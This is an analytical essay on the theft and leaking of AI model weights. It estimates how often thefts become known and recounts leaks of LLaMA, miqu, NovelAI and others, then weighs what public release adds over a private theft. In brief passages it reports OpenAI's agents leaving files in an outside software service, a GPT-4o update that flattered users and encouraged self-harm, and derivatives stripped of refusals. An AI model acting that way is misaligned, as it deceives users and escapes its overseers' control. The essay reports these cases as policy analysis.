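A small calculation helps to show what years without a known theft can and can't establish. Let *t* be the chance that a laboratory loses its weights in a given year, and *d* the chance that such a theft becomes publicly known. If the years and laboratories are independent, the chance of no publicly known theft over *n* laboratory-years is

(1 − *td*)ⁿ

Whether an absence of reported thefts is surprising depends on how often thefts become known. As an illustration, if five leading laboratories each had a 20 per cent chance of a theft every year, and 80 per cent of thefts became known, the chance of hearing about none in four years would be 3 per cent. If only 10 per cent became known, it would be 67 per cent.

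The value of *d* depends on the thief. Anyone who posts the weights online reveals the theft, and anyone who sells them widely will probably be discovered before long, but an intelligence service that uses a model privately may never reveal the theft. The record is therefore some evidence that *q*, the chance of a public leak, is not very high for frontier models, but it provides hardly any evidence about *s*, the chance that a thief takes the weights and keeps them private.

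Even for public leaks the evidence is limited. If every leak became known, 20 laboratory-years without one would be statistically compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a leak probability of up to about 14 per cent per laboratory per year. At that upper limit, five laboratories would together have a better than even chance of at least one leak each year. The real figure is probably lower, since companies have strengthened their defences, but the absence of leaks so far isn't enough to show it. The argument that the weights will reach everyone anyway requires *q* to be close to 1 for the particular model, and these incidents don't support a number that high.

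### What would settle it

The most direct test would be an authorised theft, in which a laboratory hires a team with the people, time and budget of one of RAND's attacker classes to copy out a dummy file as large as a real model and guarded in the same way. Success would show that attackers of that class could steal the weights. Repeated failure would support the view that the last step is hard, though only for attackers of about the same skill. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 was a move towards this kind of test, but the tester was not trying to remove weights.

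Decoys, such as the fake weights in Anthropic's 2024 plans, would give evidence about real intruders. If intruders who get into a company regularly find and copy the decoys, the barriers around the real weights are probably weak. If they get into other systems but never reach the decoys, that suggests the inner defences work. The decoys would need the same defences as the real files, since a decoy that is easier to reach would only measure how easily thieves are fooled.

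Old records can help reveal thefts that nobody noticed at the time. When OpenAI investigated its agents, it traced the first file they had left in the software service to 20 April, three months before the alert that led to the investigation. Laboratories could likewise search past records of access to weights whenever somebody discovers a new method of attack. Such a search could prove that the lack of reported thefts had been misleading, but finding nothing would be reassuring only if the records were complete and an intruder could not have altered them.

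Those methods depend on companies being willing to share the results, so they can't by themselves distinguish a secure company from a secretive one. Linch proposes compulsory reporting of serious incidents and independent auditors for models in internal use. Confidential reports to a government body would be enough if the body published totals, including the number of attempts that got close to the weights and failed. Many near misses and no thefts would be good evidence that the last step is difficult, while reports of previously unknown thefts would show the opposite.

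A stolen model might also turn up on someone else's servers, where a secret phrase of the kind Banerjee describes would identify it. Similar behavior in a rival model would be much weaker evidence of theft, because distillation can also produce it.

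## How often stolen or leaked code and models become public

At least six AI models have become freely downloadable against their developers' wishes or before the developers were ready. Hackers broke into the developer's own servers in only one case, NovelAI in 2022. The other five models apparently leaked from copies that their developers had already placed outside their own systems. None of the six was a closed frontier model. These leaks, and a longer record of stolen software, give a rough idea of how often a private copy becomes public.

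### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan, launched a generator of anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Customers paid $10 to $25 a month to use it through a website and never received the weights. According to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), hackers attacked the company's server three days after the launch and released the model with its training code. People shared the files by torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single website has to host it.

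The model and tutorials for using it spread quickly on Chinese social media. On 30 November, almost eight weeks after the theft, Anlatan (2022) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files, along with 23 copies of that repository. The company had caught the same user once before.

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong estimated the leak's effect on a Chinese commission site by comparing orders for anime character drawings with orders for wallpapers, which the model was unlikely to do well. Their results amount to a 47 per cent fall in average prices and rises of 235 per cent in the number of orders and 76 per cent in revenue. They reported a 64 per cent fall in prices and rises of 121 per cent in orders and 56 per cent in revenue, because they read changes in logarithms as percentages. The reported changes in prices and orders would mean that revenue fell by a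 fifth, since 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.80. Other image generators were also improving at the time, so the leak may not explain all of the changes.

NovelAI had made its model by training Stable Diffusion further on anime pictures, and Stable Diffusion's weights were already public. The thieves released a valuable specialised product, but the public already had the general ability to generate images.

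NovelAI looks like an exception to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s statement that there were no confirmed thefts of weights, since its developer, Anlatan, complained to GitHub about a user distributing "our model and development code". The statement is easier to defend if it refers only to the leading developers.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. A torrent of the weights appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. An engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones found that they matched. CyberScoop reported that somebody asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own GitHub page. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from,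 but said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

The largest LLaMA model needed expensive hardware, but users soon ran smaller versions on a single graphics chip or a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes Meta's vetting of researchers as apparently minimal.

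LLaMA was good for its size but well behind the frontier. Meta reported that on many tests the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was 13 times larger but nearly three years old. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the largest LLaMA scored 63 per cent, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 70 per cent. Eleven days after the leak, OpenAI launched GPT-4, which scored 86 per cent.

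A public leak makes the same file available as a release, so it can do nearly all the same harm, but it benefits honest users less. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the time, points out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. A team at Stanford held back the weights of a model it had built on LLaMA while it discussed the matter with Meta.

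The third leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan. People suspected from its behaviour that the model was Mistral's. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had watermarked that copy with a hidden mark of its origin, which may help to trace a leak but didn't prevent this one.

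Mensch called miqu an old model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's openly available Llama 2. It was still better than most models the public could download. The Decoder reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests, and that on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, which was then ten months old. Of these three leaks, miqu came closest to the frontier in general ability, although the leaked copy was compressed and a few early benchmarks are weak evidence.

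### Leaks just before a planned release

Three other models leaked shortly before their developers intended to publish them. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* records that the original Stable Diffusion reportedly reached 4chan before its release in August 2022. A larger model from the same developer, Stability AI's SDXL 0.9, leaked the next summer. Stability AI had given researchers the weights and announced an open release for mid-July 2023. Civitai (2023), a site for sharing image models, noted that testers and other creators had early access and that copies were on torrent sites. By 9 July Stability AI was letting anyone download the model.

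The leak nearest to the frontier came in July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* described a file of almost 820 gigabytes on 4chan, apparently from a Hugging Face repository. Meta published the same model as Llama 3.1 405B soon afterward, so the leak made it public only about a day early. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 that Epoch was tracking at the time of its release.

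| Model and date | Who could get the weights beforehand | How they got out | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Researchers with early access | Someone reportedly posted them on 4chan | A leading image model, days from release |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The developer | Hackers broke in | A specialised version of a public model |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers | Torrent on 4chan | Behind ChatGPT, and far behind GPT-4 |
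| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Researchers, testers and creators | Torrent sites | A strong image model, about to be released |
| miqu, January 2024 | Mistral and early-access customers | A customer's employee | Behind GPT-4, in compressed form |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta and people with repository access | A Hugging Face repository, apparently by accident | Second on Epoch's index, a day from release |

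No comparable leak of weights seems to have become widely known since then. According to Fortune (2026), the group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could only use the running model, which it found partly with information from an earlier leak.

In most of these cases, many people outside the company had a copy. If *k* people hold the file and each has an independent chance *r* of posting it, the chance that it becomes public is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. For illustration, if 1,000 people hold the file and each has a 1-in-500 chance of posting it, that is 86 per cent. With 20 people it is 4 per cent. Sharing weights with selected researchers or customers can therefore come close to publishing them. A laboratory that keeps its weights on a few servers is less exposed to this risk, so LLaMA is good evidence about weights that are shared but poor evidence about weights that are kept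 in-house.

Removing a leaked file is much harder than preventing the leak. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 4,216 working links to models that a 4chan community used to make fake sexual images. The original platforms had deleted 63 per cent of these models at least once, yet people could still download them elsewhere. The study covered only working links, so it doesn't show how many deleted models disappeared entirely. But Anlatan had a similar experience, and so did Anthropic. The Decoder counted more than 8,000 copies of Anthropic's accidentally exposed Claude Code source on GitHub, despite mass takedowns.

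### What happened to stolen software

Too few models have leaked to establish a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases. Proprietary software has a longer history, and its source code, the instructions that programmers write, is also a secret that thieves can copy. The table covers some of the best-known cases. For the suspected state thefts, the last column means that no public copy is known.

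| Thief | Case | What the thief took | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified, from a partner's copy | Microsoft, 2004 | Part of the code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 | The code |
| Unidentified | Microsoft, 2020 | Code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 | The code, on 4chan |
| Unidentified | Twitch, 2021 | The streaming site's code and records of payments to its users | About 125 gigabytes, on 4chan |
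| Criminals (Lapsus$) | Nvidia, 2022 | Code and employees' credentials | Part of the haul |
| Criminals (Lapsus$) | Samsung, 2022 | Code for Galaxy phones | About 190 gigabytes |
| Unidentified | Okta, 2022 | Code for its login software | No known copy |
| A former employee, according to the company | Yandex, 2023 | Code for its search engine and other services | About 45 gigabytes |
| A hacker | Suno, 2025 | Code from an AI music company | Details reached journalists |
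| Criminals (TeamPCP) | GitHub, 2026 | About 3,800 internal repositories | An alleged offer for sale |
| Suspected Chinese state | Google, 2009 to 2010 | Intellectual property, reportedly including code for its password system | None |
| Russian foreign intelligence, according to the US government | Microsoft, 2020 | Some code for Azure, Intune and Exchange | None |
| Russian foreign intelligence, according to the US government | FireEye, 2020 | Tools for testing clients' security | None |
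| A state, according to the company | F5, 2025 | Code for its networking products and details of unrepaired flaws | None |

Code from six of the nine thefts in the upper part of the table ended up on the internet, but none from the four suspected state thefts did. This difference is consistent with the reasons Banerjee gives for a state to keep a stolen model secret.

The companies often had to rely on the thieves' own announcements to learn how bad a theft was. Lapsus$ posted files to pressure its victims. TeamPCP allegedly advertised GitHub's stolen repositories for sale, according to the security company Wiz. WSO2's *Unauthorized access to GitHub's internal repositories* (2026) quotes GitHub as finding the group's count "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. By contrast, Okta received a warning of suspicious activity from GitHub, according to CNCF's *Okta Source Code Theft*,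 and without it the theft might never have become known.

The breach at Suno, an AI company, apparently did not expose its model weights. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* quotes the company as saying that the breach, which it discovered in November 2025, mainly involved outdated code. The public learned of it only later. The code reportedly showed how Suno had collected millions of songs, so even old code can reveal a company's methods.

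The two Windows leaks took different routes. In 2004 investigators traced the code to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner licensed to use it. The miqu leak similarly came from a customer. The person who posted the Windows XP code in 2020 claimed that hackers had been passing it around privately for years. If so, the theft would have seemed private until the code was posted.

The code that Russian intruders took from Microsoft could still become public. The intruders had entered many organisations through a compromised update to SolarWinds network software. In January 2021 a website called SolarLeaks offered to sell what it described as Microsoft's files for $600,000. No genuine code is known to have surfaced there, and many researchers suspected a hoax.

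### The Shadow Brokers

A state that steals a model and keeps it secret can still have it stolen or leaked. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many computers didn't have it. Four weeks after EternalBlue's release, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused about $10 billion in damage.

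Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the NSA's tools. The CIA suffered a similar loss when Joshua Schulte, one of its programmers, copied its hacking tools in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing documents about them in March 2017. Two of the world's most secretive agencies thus lost control of some of their most sensitive software within a few years. An insider at a foreign intelligence service could likewise leak a model that the service had stolen.

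Secrets can also pass from one state to another without reaching the public. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools when the Americans used them in an attack. In the marginal-risk formula, this is a second private theft, which adds to the harm *T* without making the weights public.

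That kind of capture is less likely for a model. Hacking tools have to run on or near the target's computers, where the target may find them, while a spy agency can use a stolen model without the weights leaving its own building. The risk rises if the agency distributes copies to the army, other ministries and domestic companies.

How soon stolen files become public also matters. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release were about three years old, dating from 2013. The CIA's tools appeared on WikiLeaks about ten months after Schulte copied them. Old hacking tools can remain dangerous because many people never install security updates, but open-weight models currently catch up with closed ones in three to eight months. If a thief took a newly launched model and the weights became public ten months later, the public would probably already have something comparable, unless open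 models were slow to match its dangerous abilities. The relevant base rate is therefore how often stolen files are published within months of the theft, which is lower than how often they are ever published.

### What four cases without a publication can prove

Let *p* be the chance that the public eventually gets a copy after a state steals code. If the thefts are independent, the chance of seeing no publication in *n* thefts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with such a record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

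*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is known as the rule of three. It works well for large *n* but overstates the limit for small *n*.

| State thefts with no publication | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

The four cases in the software table are thus consistent with a publication rate anywhere from zero to slightly more than one in two. The thefts from Microsoft and FireEye belonged to a single Russian campaign, and counting them as one leaves three independent cases and raises the upper limit to 63 per cent. It would take 59 independent thefts without a publication to bring the limit down to 5 per cent.

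These are upper limits, and the most likely value is much lower. But they show that the record gives little support to a confident claim that states never let stolen code out. They don't support the opposite claim either. If a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a particular model, this route would add only about 26 percentage points to *q*, the chance that the weights become public, even if publication followed theft 53 per cent of the time. *q* could come close to 1 only if other thieves accounted for most of the risk or several states stole the same model. If three states each held a stolen copy and each copy had an independent 26 per cent chance of getting out, the chance that at least one did would be about 59 per cent.

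Thefts are discovered less often when the thieves don't publish what they took, so known cases overstate how often stolen code becomes public. Suppose that criminals steal code 100 times and publish it 20 times, and that all 20 publications become known, along with eight of the other 80 thefts. An observer would count 20 publications in 28 known thefts and conclude that 71 per cent of stolen code becomes public, although the true figure is 20 per cent. The count above of six publications in nine cases has the same bias, and more of it, because famous leaks are the easiest to list.

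For states, this bias makes the absence of publications somewhat more reassuring. Intelligence services have probably stolen code many more times than anyone has reported, and if they had published it, people would have noticed the files. With 36 more secret thefts and no publications, the upper limit would fall from 53 to about 7 per cent. But nobody knows how many such thefts there were or how many attempts failed.

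The files might also have appeared without anyone knowing that a state had taken them. Nobody has publicly identified the thieves behind the Twitch leak or the Windows XP leak. If one of them worked for a government, the count is no longer zero. States do sometimes publish what they steal, often under the name of an invented hacker group. In 2014, intruders who the FBI said worked for North Korea put unreleased films and private emails from Sony Pictures online. They were trying to punish the company, not acquire technology, so the case may be a poor guide to what a state would do with a stolen AI model.

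### From source code to terabytes of weights

Hundreds or thousands of engineers may need to read and copy a company's source code to do their jobs, but most of them can use an AI model through an internal interface without handling the weights file. A laboratory that restricts access in this way should have fewer potential leakers than Yandex or Twitch had, so the record of software leaks may overstate the risk for closed weights.

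Models are also much larger than leaked code. The Windows code that leaked in 2004 took up about 200 megabytes compressed, and the Yandex files about 45 gigabytes. A model like Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which is 7,000 times as much as the Windows code and 31 times as much as the Yandex files. Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits on outgoing traffic so low that even an intruder who has taken over much of its network would struggle to copy a model out undetected. It says that setting the limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which has helped it detect other problems.

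Once one person gets the weights past the company's limits, everyone else can copy them at full speed, so the size of the file offers hardly any protection. People shared the leaked Llama 3.1 file even though it was almost 820 gigabytes. Over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second, that file takes about 18 hours to download, and a 1.4-terabyte file takes about 31 hours.

A partial leak of a model's weights is also less useful than a partial leak of code. A few source files can reveal a flaw or a trade secret, but a random tenth of a model's weights will usually not run as a useful model. A complete set of weights is much more useful than most stolen code, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model at once, without needing anything like the audience and server network that Twitch's code depends on. A laptop could be enough for LLaMA, but a model the size of Kimi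 K3 needs data-centre equipment, so a public leak would at first mainly benefit people who own or can rent it.

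## What public release adds that a private theft does not

When a model's weights become public, people with no connection to the developer shrink the files to fit cheaper hardware, write software to run them, rent out access, fine-tune new versions and share fixes. A thief who keeps a model secret gets none of this help, because asking for it would reveal the theft. How people use open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much the help is worth.

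### The first days of Kimi K3

According to *Kimi K3 GGUF*, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Unsloth released smaller versions on 29 July. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models on one's own machines, made them by storing each weight less precisely, a form of compression called quantisation. It then measured how often each version's top-ranked next token matched the full model's.

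| Version | File size | Memory needed | Same first choice as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,560 GB | 1.6 TB | 100% |
| 2-bit, larger | 861 GB | 880 GB | 90% |
| 2-bit, smaller | 711 GB | 726 GB | 84% |
| 1-bit | 594 GB | 610 GB | 79% |

Unsloth calls these percentages accuracy, but they measure agreement with the full model, not test performance. Disagreement can matter more in code, where one wrong token can break a program, than in an essay, where a different word may do just as well. One user asked both the 2-bit version and Moonshot's own service to program an animation of a bursting aquarium, and another user noticed that the glass had vanished from the 2-bit model's animation.

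Compression shrinks Kimi K3 less than it shrank Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, because Moonshot already publishes most of K3's weights at 4 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes cutting that model's size by about 80 per cent in 2025, from 1.09 terabytes to 245 gigabytes. The smaller version ran on one 24-gigabyte graphics card with 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, though at about 5 tokens a second.

Compressing a model well also takes skill. By Unsloth's measurements, someone else's 619-gigabyte version of Kimi K3 was far worse than Unsloth's smallest version, despite being larger. The 619-gigabyte version had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) of 55, compared with 2.6 for Unsloth's and 1.5 for the full model. Unsloth was judging its own product, but users of a public model can try several versions themselves and keep the best, whereas a private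 thief has only the version it makes.

Several common programs can load the compressed files, including llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. Unsloth's engineers found that llama.cpp failed on large batches of text until they quadrupled one of its limits, and they published the fix.

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. Moonshot has published six engineering repositories in all, including the software that spreads the model's experts over many chips. People who download a leaked model get help from other users but may not get the developer's report or software, so a planned release can spread a model's abilities faster than a leak of the same file.

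### Downloads and modified versions

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a large one once and serve it to thousands of people.

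About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By 23 May 2026, the ten most popular models with 1 to 5 billion parameters had together been downloaded 844 million times, compared with 119 million for the ten most popular models above 250 billion. Those larger models are still downloaded in large numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, had 11.7 million downloads.

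Many people download a derivative model instead of the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, models with additional general training for 16 per cent and compressed models for 4 per cent. This activity is also concentrated on smaller models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that people mostly talked about fine-tuning smaller models, and that about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning were requests for help.

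Some derivatives of released models are made to answer requests that the original models would refuse. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 such derivatives, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Excluding compressed copies, about 89 appeared each month until late 2025, when a tool automated most of the work of making them. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

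10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these models. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud or similar purposes, and the rest as usable for either legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, as the models were becoming easier to install. Ease of installation therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

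These counts have limits. They cover listings, so the same model can appear more than once, and the search could miss models whose makers didn't advertise the lack of refusals. An AI model sorted the entries. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41 per cent of them, and the search ended more than four months before Kimi K3's release, so it can't show how many people will modify a model of K3's size. A malicious application on GitHub also doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. The clearest evidence of harm is for images. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

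Modified versions also make safety tests less useful. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer tests one model before release, but other people then use dozens of modified versions that nobody tested. They cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Doing the same to Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters, would cost more, but only one person has to pay for it because everyone else can download the result.

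The developer can't recall any of these copies. OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Moonshot can't withdraw its July Kimi model either. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Anyone who wants the stronger abilities can keep using the earlier model.

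### The burst after the LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA on 3 March 2023 comes closest to a natural experiment of the effects of public release. The same files that had been restricted to a group of researchers became available to anyone online, and Meta had not prepared a public launch that could explain what followed.

A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran compressed versions of the model on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March a team at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version fine-tuned for less than $600 to follow instructions. By the end of the month, other groups had produced similar chatbots, including Vicuna and GPT4All. The effects have lasted. Unsloth's guide to running Kimi K3 uses llama.cpp, and a busy online forum for people who run their own models is still called r/LocalLLaMA. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of that forum, records users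 reporting bugs, asking for compressed versions, helping each other with fine-tuning and donating computing power.

The same process followed the release of Kimi K3, though the first widely used tools took a week to appear in 2023, while the compressed files took two days in 2026. Once Meta's weights were public, users didn't need the company's consent to begin.

A secret theft should not lead outsiders to build on a model in this way, but no secret theft of frontier weights is known, so a direct comparison isn't possible. The closest comparison is with GPT-4, which came out the same month that LLaMA leaked. GPT-4 attracted much more attention, yet outsiders produced no compressed or modified copies of it because they didn't have the weights. If an intelligence service had secretly held those weights, hobbyists still couldn't have made such copies.

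The leak's effect is hard to isolate. Academic teams like Stanford's could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately, so some of the new models might have appeared without the leak. ChatGPT had also made people eager for a version they could run themselves, and a leak when interest was lower might have had less effect. But Meta probably wouldn't have approved most of the hobbyists who tried llama.cpp in its first weeks for research access.

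### What it takes to run 1.4 terabytes

LLaMA's smaller versions fitted on a laptop, and Kimi K3 doesn't. To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of it, so holding 1.4 terabytes takes

1,400 GB ÷ 80 GB = 17.5, or 18 chips

Kimi K3's actual files are a little larger and the model needs some working space, which raises the requirement to 1.6 terabytes and at least 20 chips. Companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so in practice the user needs three servers, or 24 chips in total. Newer chips have more memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300s has about 2.3 terabytes and could hold the whole model, although Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, says no single machine can.

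Going by two published prices, each chip costs about $100 to $250 a day. Nathan Lambert estimated in April 2026 that about 100 H100s cost $10,000 a day, which is about $100 a day for each chip, or just over $4 an hour. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, advertises a dedicated chip at $7,600 a month, or about $250 a day. The lower price is for an older chip, so users of newer ones will probably pay closer to $250.

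| What the user wants to run | Chips | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit version | 4 B200s | $400 to $1,000 |
| 2-bit version | 8 B200s | $800 to $2,000 |
| Full model on newer chips | 8 B300s | $800 to $2,000 |
| Full model on older chips | 24 H100s | $2,400 to $6,000 |
| Full model for many users at once | 64 | $6,400 to $16,000 |

Unsloth ran the 1-bit version on four B200s, and one of its users ran the 2-bit version on eight. The last row uses Moonshot AI's recommendation of 64 or more chips for serving the model.

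RAND's attacker classes can be used to estimate who could afford to run the model, although RAND set their budgets for stealing weights, not running them. An amateur with $1,000 could rent the hardware for the 1-bit version for 1 to 2.5 days. A lone professional with $10,000 could rent it for 10 to 25 days. A criminal syndicate with $1 million could run the full model on 24 older chips for at least five months.

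### Whether weights alone are enough

Lambert gave his price while arguing that people exaggerate the danger of publishing weights. His Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* responded to fears that someone would soon publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He pointed out that a deployed system has three parts: the weights, the harness, and the computing power and software needed to run the model. The harness is software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and manages long tasks.

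Somebody who downloads the weights still needs the hardware to run them. Lambert guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100s, though he stressed that these figures were rough. Far fewer people can obtain that much hardware than can download a file. He concluded that such a model would give the best attackers stronger tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

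Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that the largest open-weight models take so much computing and expertise to run and fine-tune that the added risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Several of the paper's writers work for Z.ai, which publishes such models, but the download figures support the same conclusion. In *Do you planning to make distill versions*, posted on Moonshot's page, a user called AsThirtyThree asked for a version of Kimi K3 with 14 or 27 billion parameters for "poor users like me".

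Hosting lowers the hardware barrier more than compression does, because users don't need to own or even rent the hardware. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output from Kimi K3. The 1-bit version on four rented chips produced 36 tokens a second, or 3.1 million a day. Buying that many tokens from Moonshot would cost $47, leaving aside the smaller charge for input, while renting the chips for a day costs $400 to $1,000. Handling several requests at once narrows the difference, but for light use buying from a host is still much cheaper.

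A host can also refuse customers and look for signs of abuse, which restores some of the control the developer gave up. But once weights are public, customers can choose between hosts. Featherless promises to keep no logs of what people ask Kimi K3, which protects a hospital's records but would also protect somebody planning an attack. 10a Labs found that another host, Venice.ai, had commissioned a model with its refusals removed and was selling access to a version for 20 cents per million input tokens. That model is small, but nothing prevents a host from offering a larger one on the same terms.

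The harness may be less of an obstacle than Lambert thought. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on a software engineering test with the company's harness and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a simple public one. On another coding test, it scored 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code and 72.9 with Moonshot's harness. Neither test measures a long attack on a company's network, where the choice of harness might matter more.

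Lambert's assumption about size also became outdated quickly. When he wrote, the largest open-weight models had about 1 trillion parameters. Three months later, Moonshot published one with 2.8 trillion. Unsloth suggests that its 1-bit version of the model can run on a powerful Apple desktop connected to a second machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. This would be slow, but a determined individual could manage it. Nobody seems to have published tests of whether a model compressed this far keeps its dangerous abilities.

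Lambert's argument is also hard to use in defence of releasing frontier weights. He called it "a total blessing" that open models reach a given ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones, because the delay lets people watch the frontier and prepare. Publishing the best models would remove that delay. Lambert campaigns for more American open models and opposed a general ban on them, but he accepted that hacking ability might at some point make a release "morally grey".

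### A state thief needs the public's help least

The three-part argument applies more strongly to a private thief than to the public. Someone who steals a closed model also gets weights without a harness, and perhaps without documentation or the software that runs them. The developer may have built the model for unusual chips that the thief doesn't have. When weights are public, users help each other fill these gaps, while a private thief has to fill them alone or steal more. In the formula for marginal risk, the gaps therefore lower *T*, the harm if only the thief has the weights, more than they lower *P*, the harm if everyone has them.

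How much it lowers *T* depends on the thief:

| Help from the public | A state with its own AI programme | A criminal group | An individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed versions | Save some chips | Save much of the rent | May bring the model onto a desktop |
| Ready-made software | Saves time | Replaces engineers the group may lack | Essential |
| Hosting | No use for secret work | Cheap, if the host doesn't object | Usually the only affordable way |
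| Versions without refusals | Its own staff can make them | Save hiring a specialist | Essential for a novice |
| Fixes and advice | Some use | Useful | Very useful |

A capable state already has engineers and chips. RAND's top class of attacker has 1,000 skilled people for the theft alone, and a government that commits that many to stealing a model can assign as many to running it. Even 100 H100s, at $10,000 a day in total, would cost it less than $4 million a year. It can also use the public software for open-weight models without revealing the theft, since that software is free to copy and often needs only modest changes to run a new model. Adapting a stolen model would probably delay such a state by weeks or months.

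The ecosystem around open models is a weak argument against publication for someone who mainly fears a rival state, because it would make a state that had already stolen the weights only a little more capable. Publication matters much more to a state that couldn't have stolen them or that has few engineers of its own.

The ecosystem around a public model mostly adds users. The chips a state controls and the number of people it trusts with the secret limit its use of a stolen model, whereas anyone who wants a public model can run it on whatever chips they have. For someone worried about criminals or lone attackers, *P* is therefore much larger than *T*. The difference is greatest for small models. It is smaller at first for a model the size of Kimi K3, because fewer people can run or modify a model that large. It should then grow as hardware gets cheaper and hosts compete, although by then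 the model will be further behind the frontier.

### Defenders get the weights too

Publication helps honest users in all the same ways, while a private theft does nothing for them. For example, when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to examine the evidence after commercial models had refused to.

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It did this before anyone had told it who the intruders were. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) wrongly reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Hugging Face had described its use of the model five days before that disclosure. The timing matters because a company under attack usually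 can't wait to learn who is responsible.

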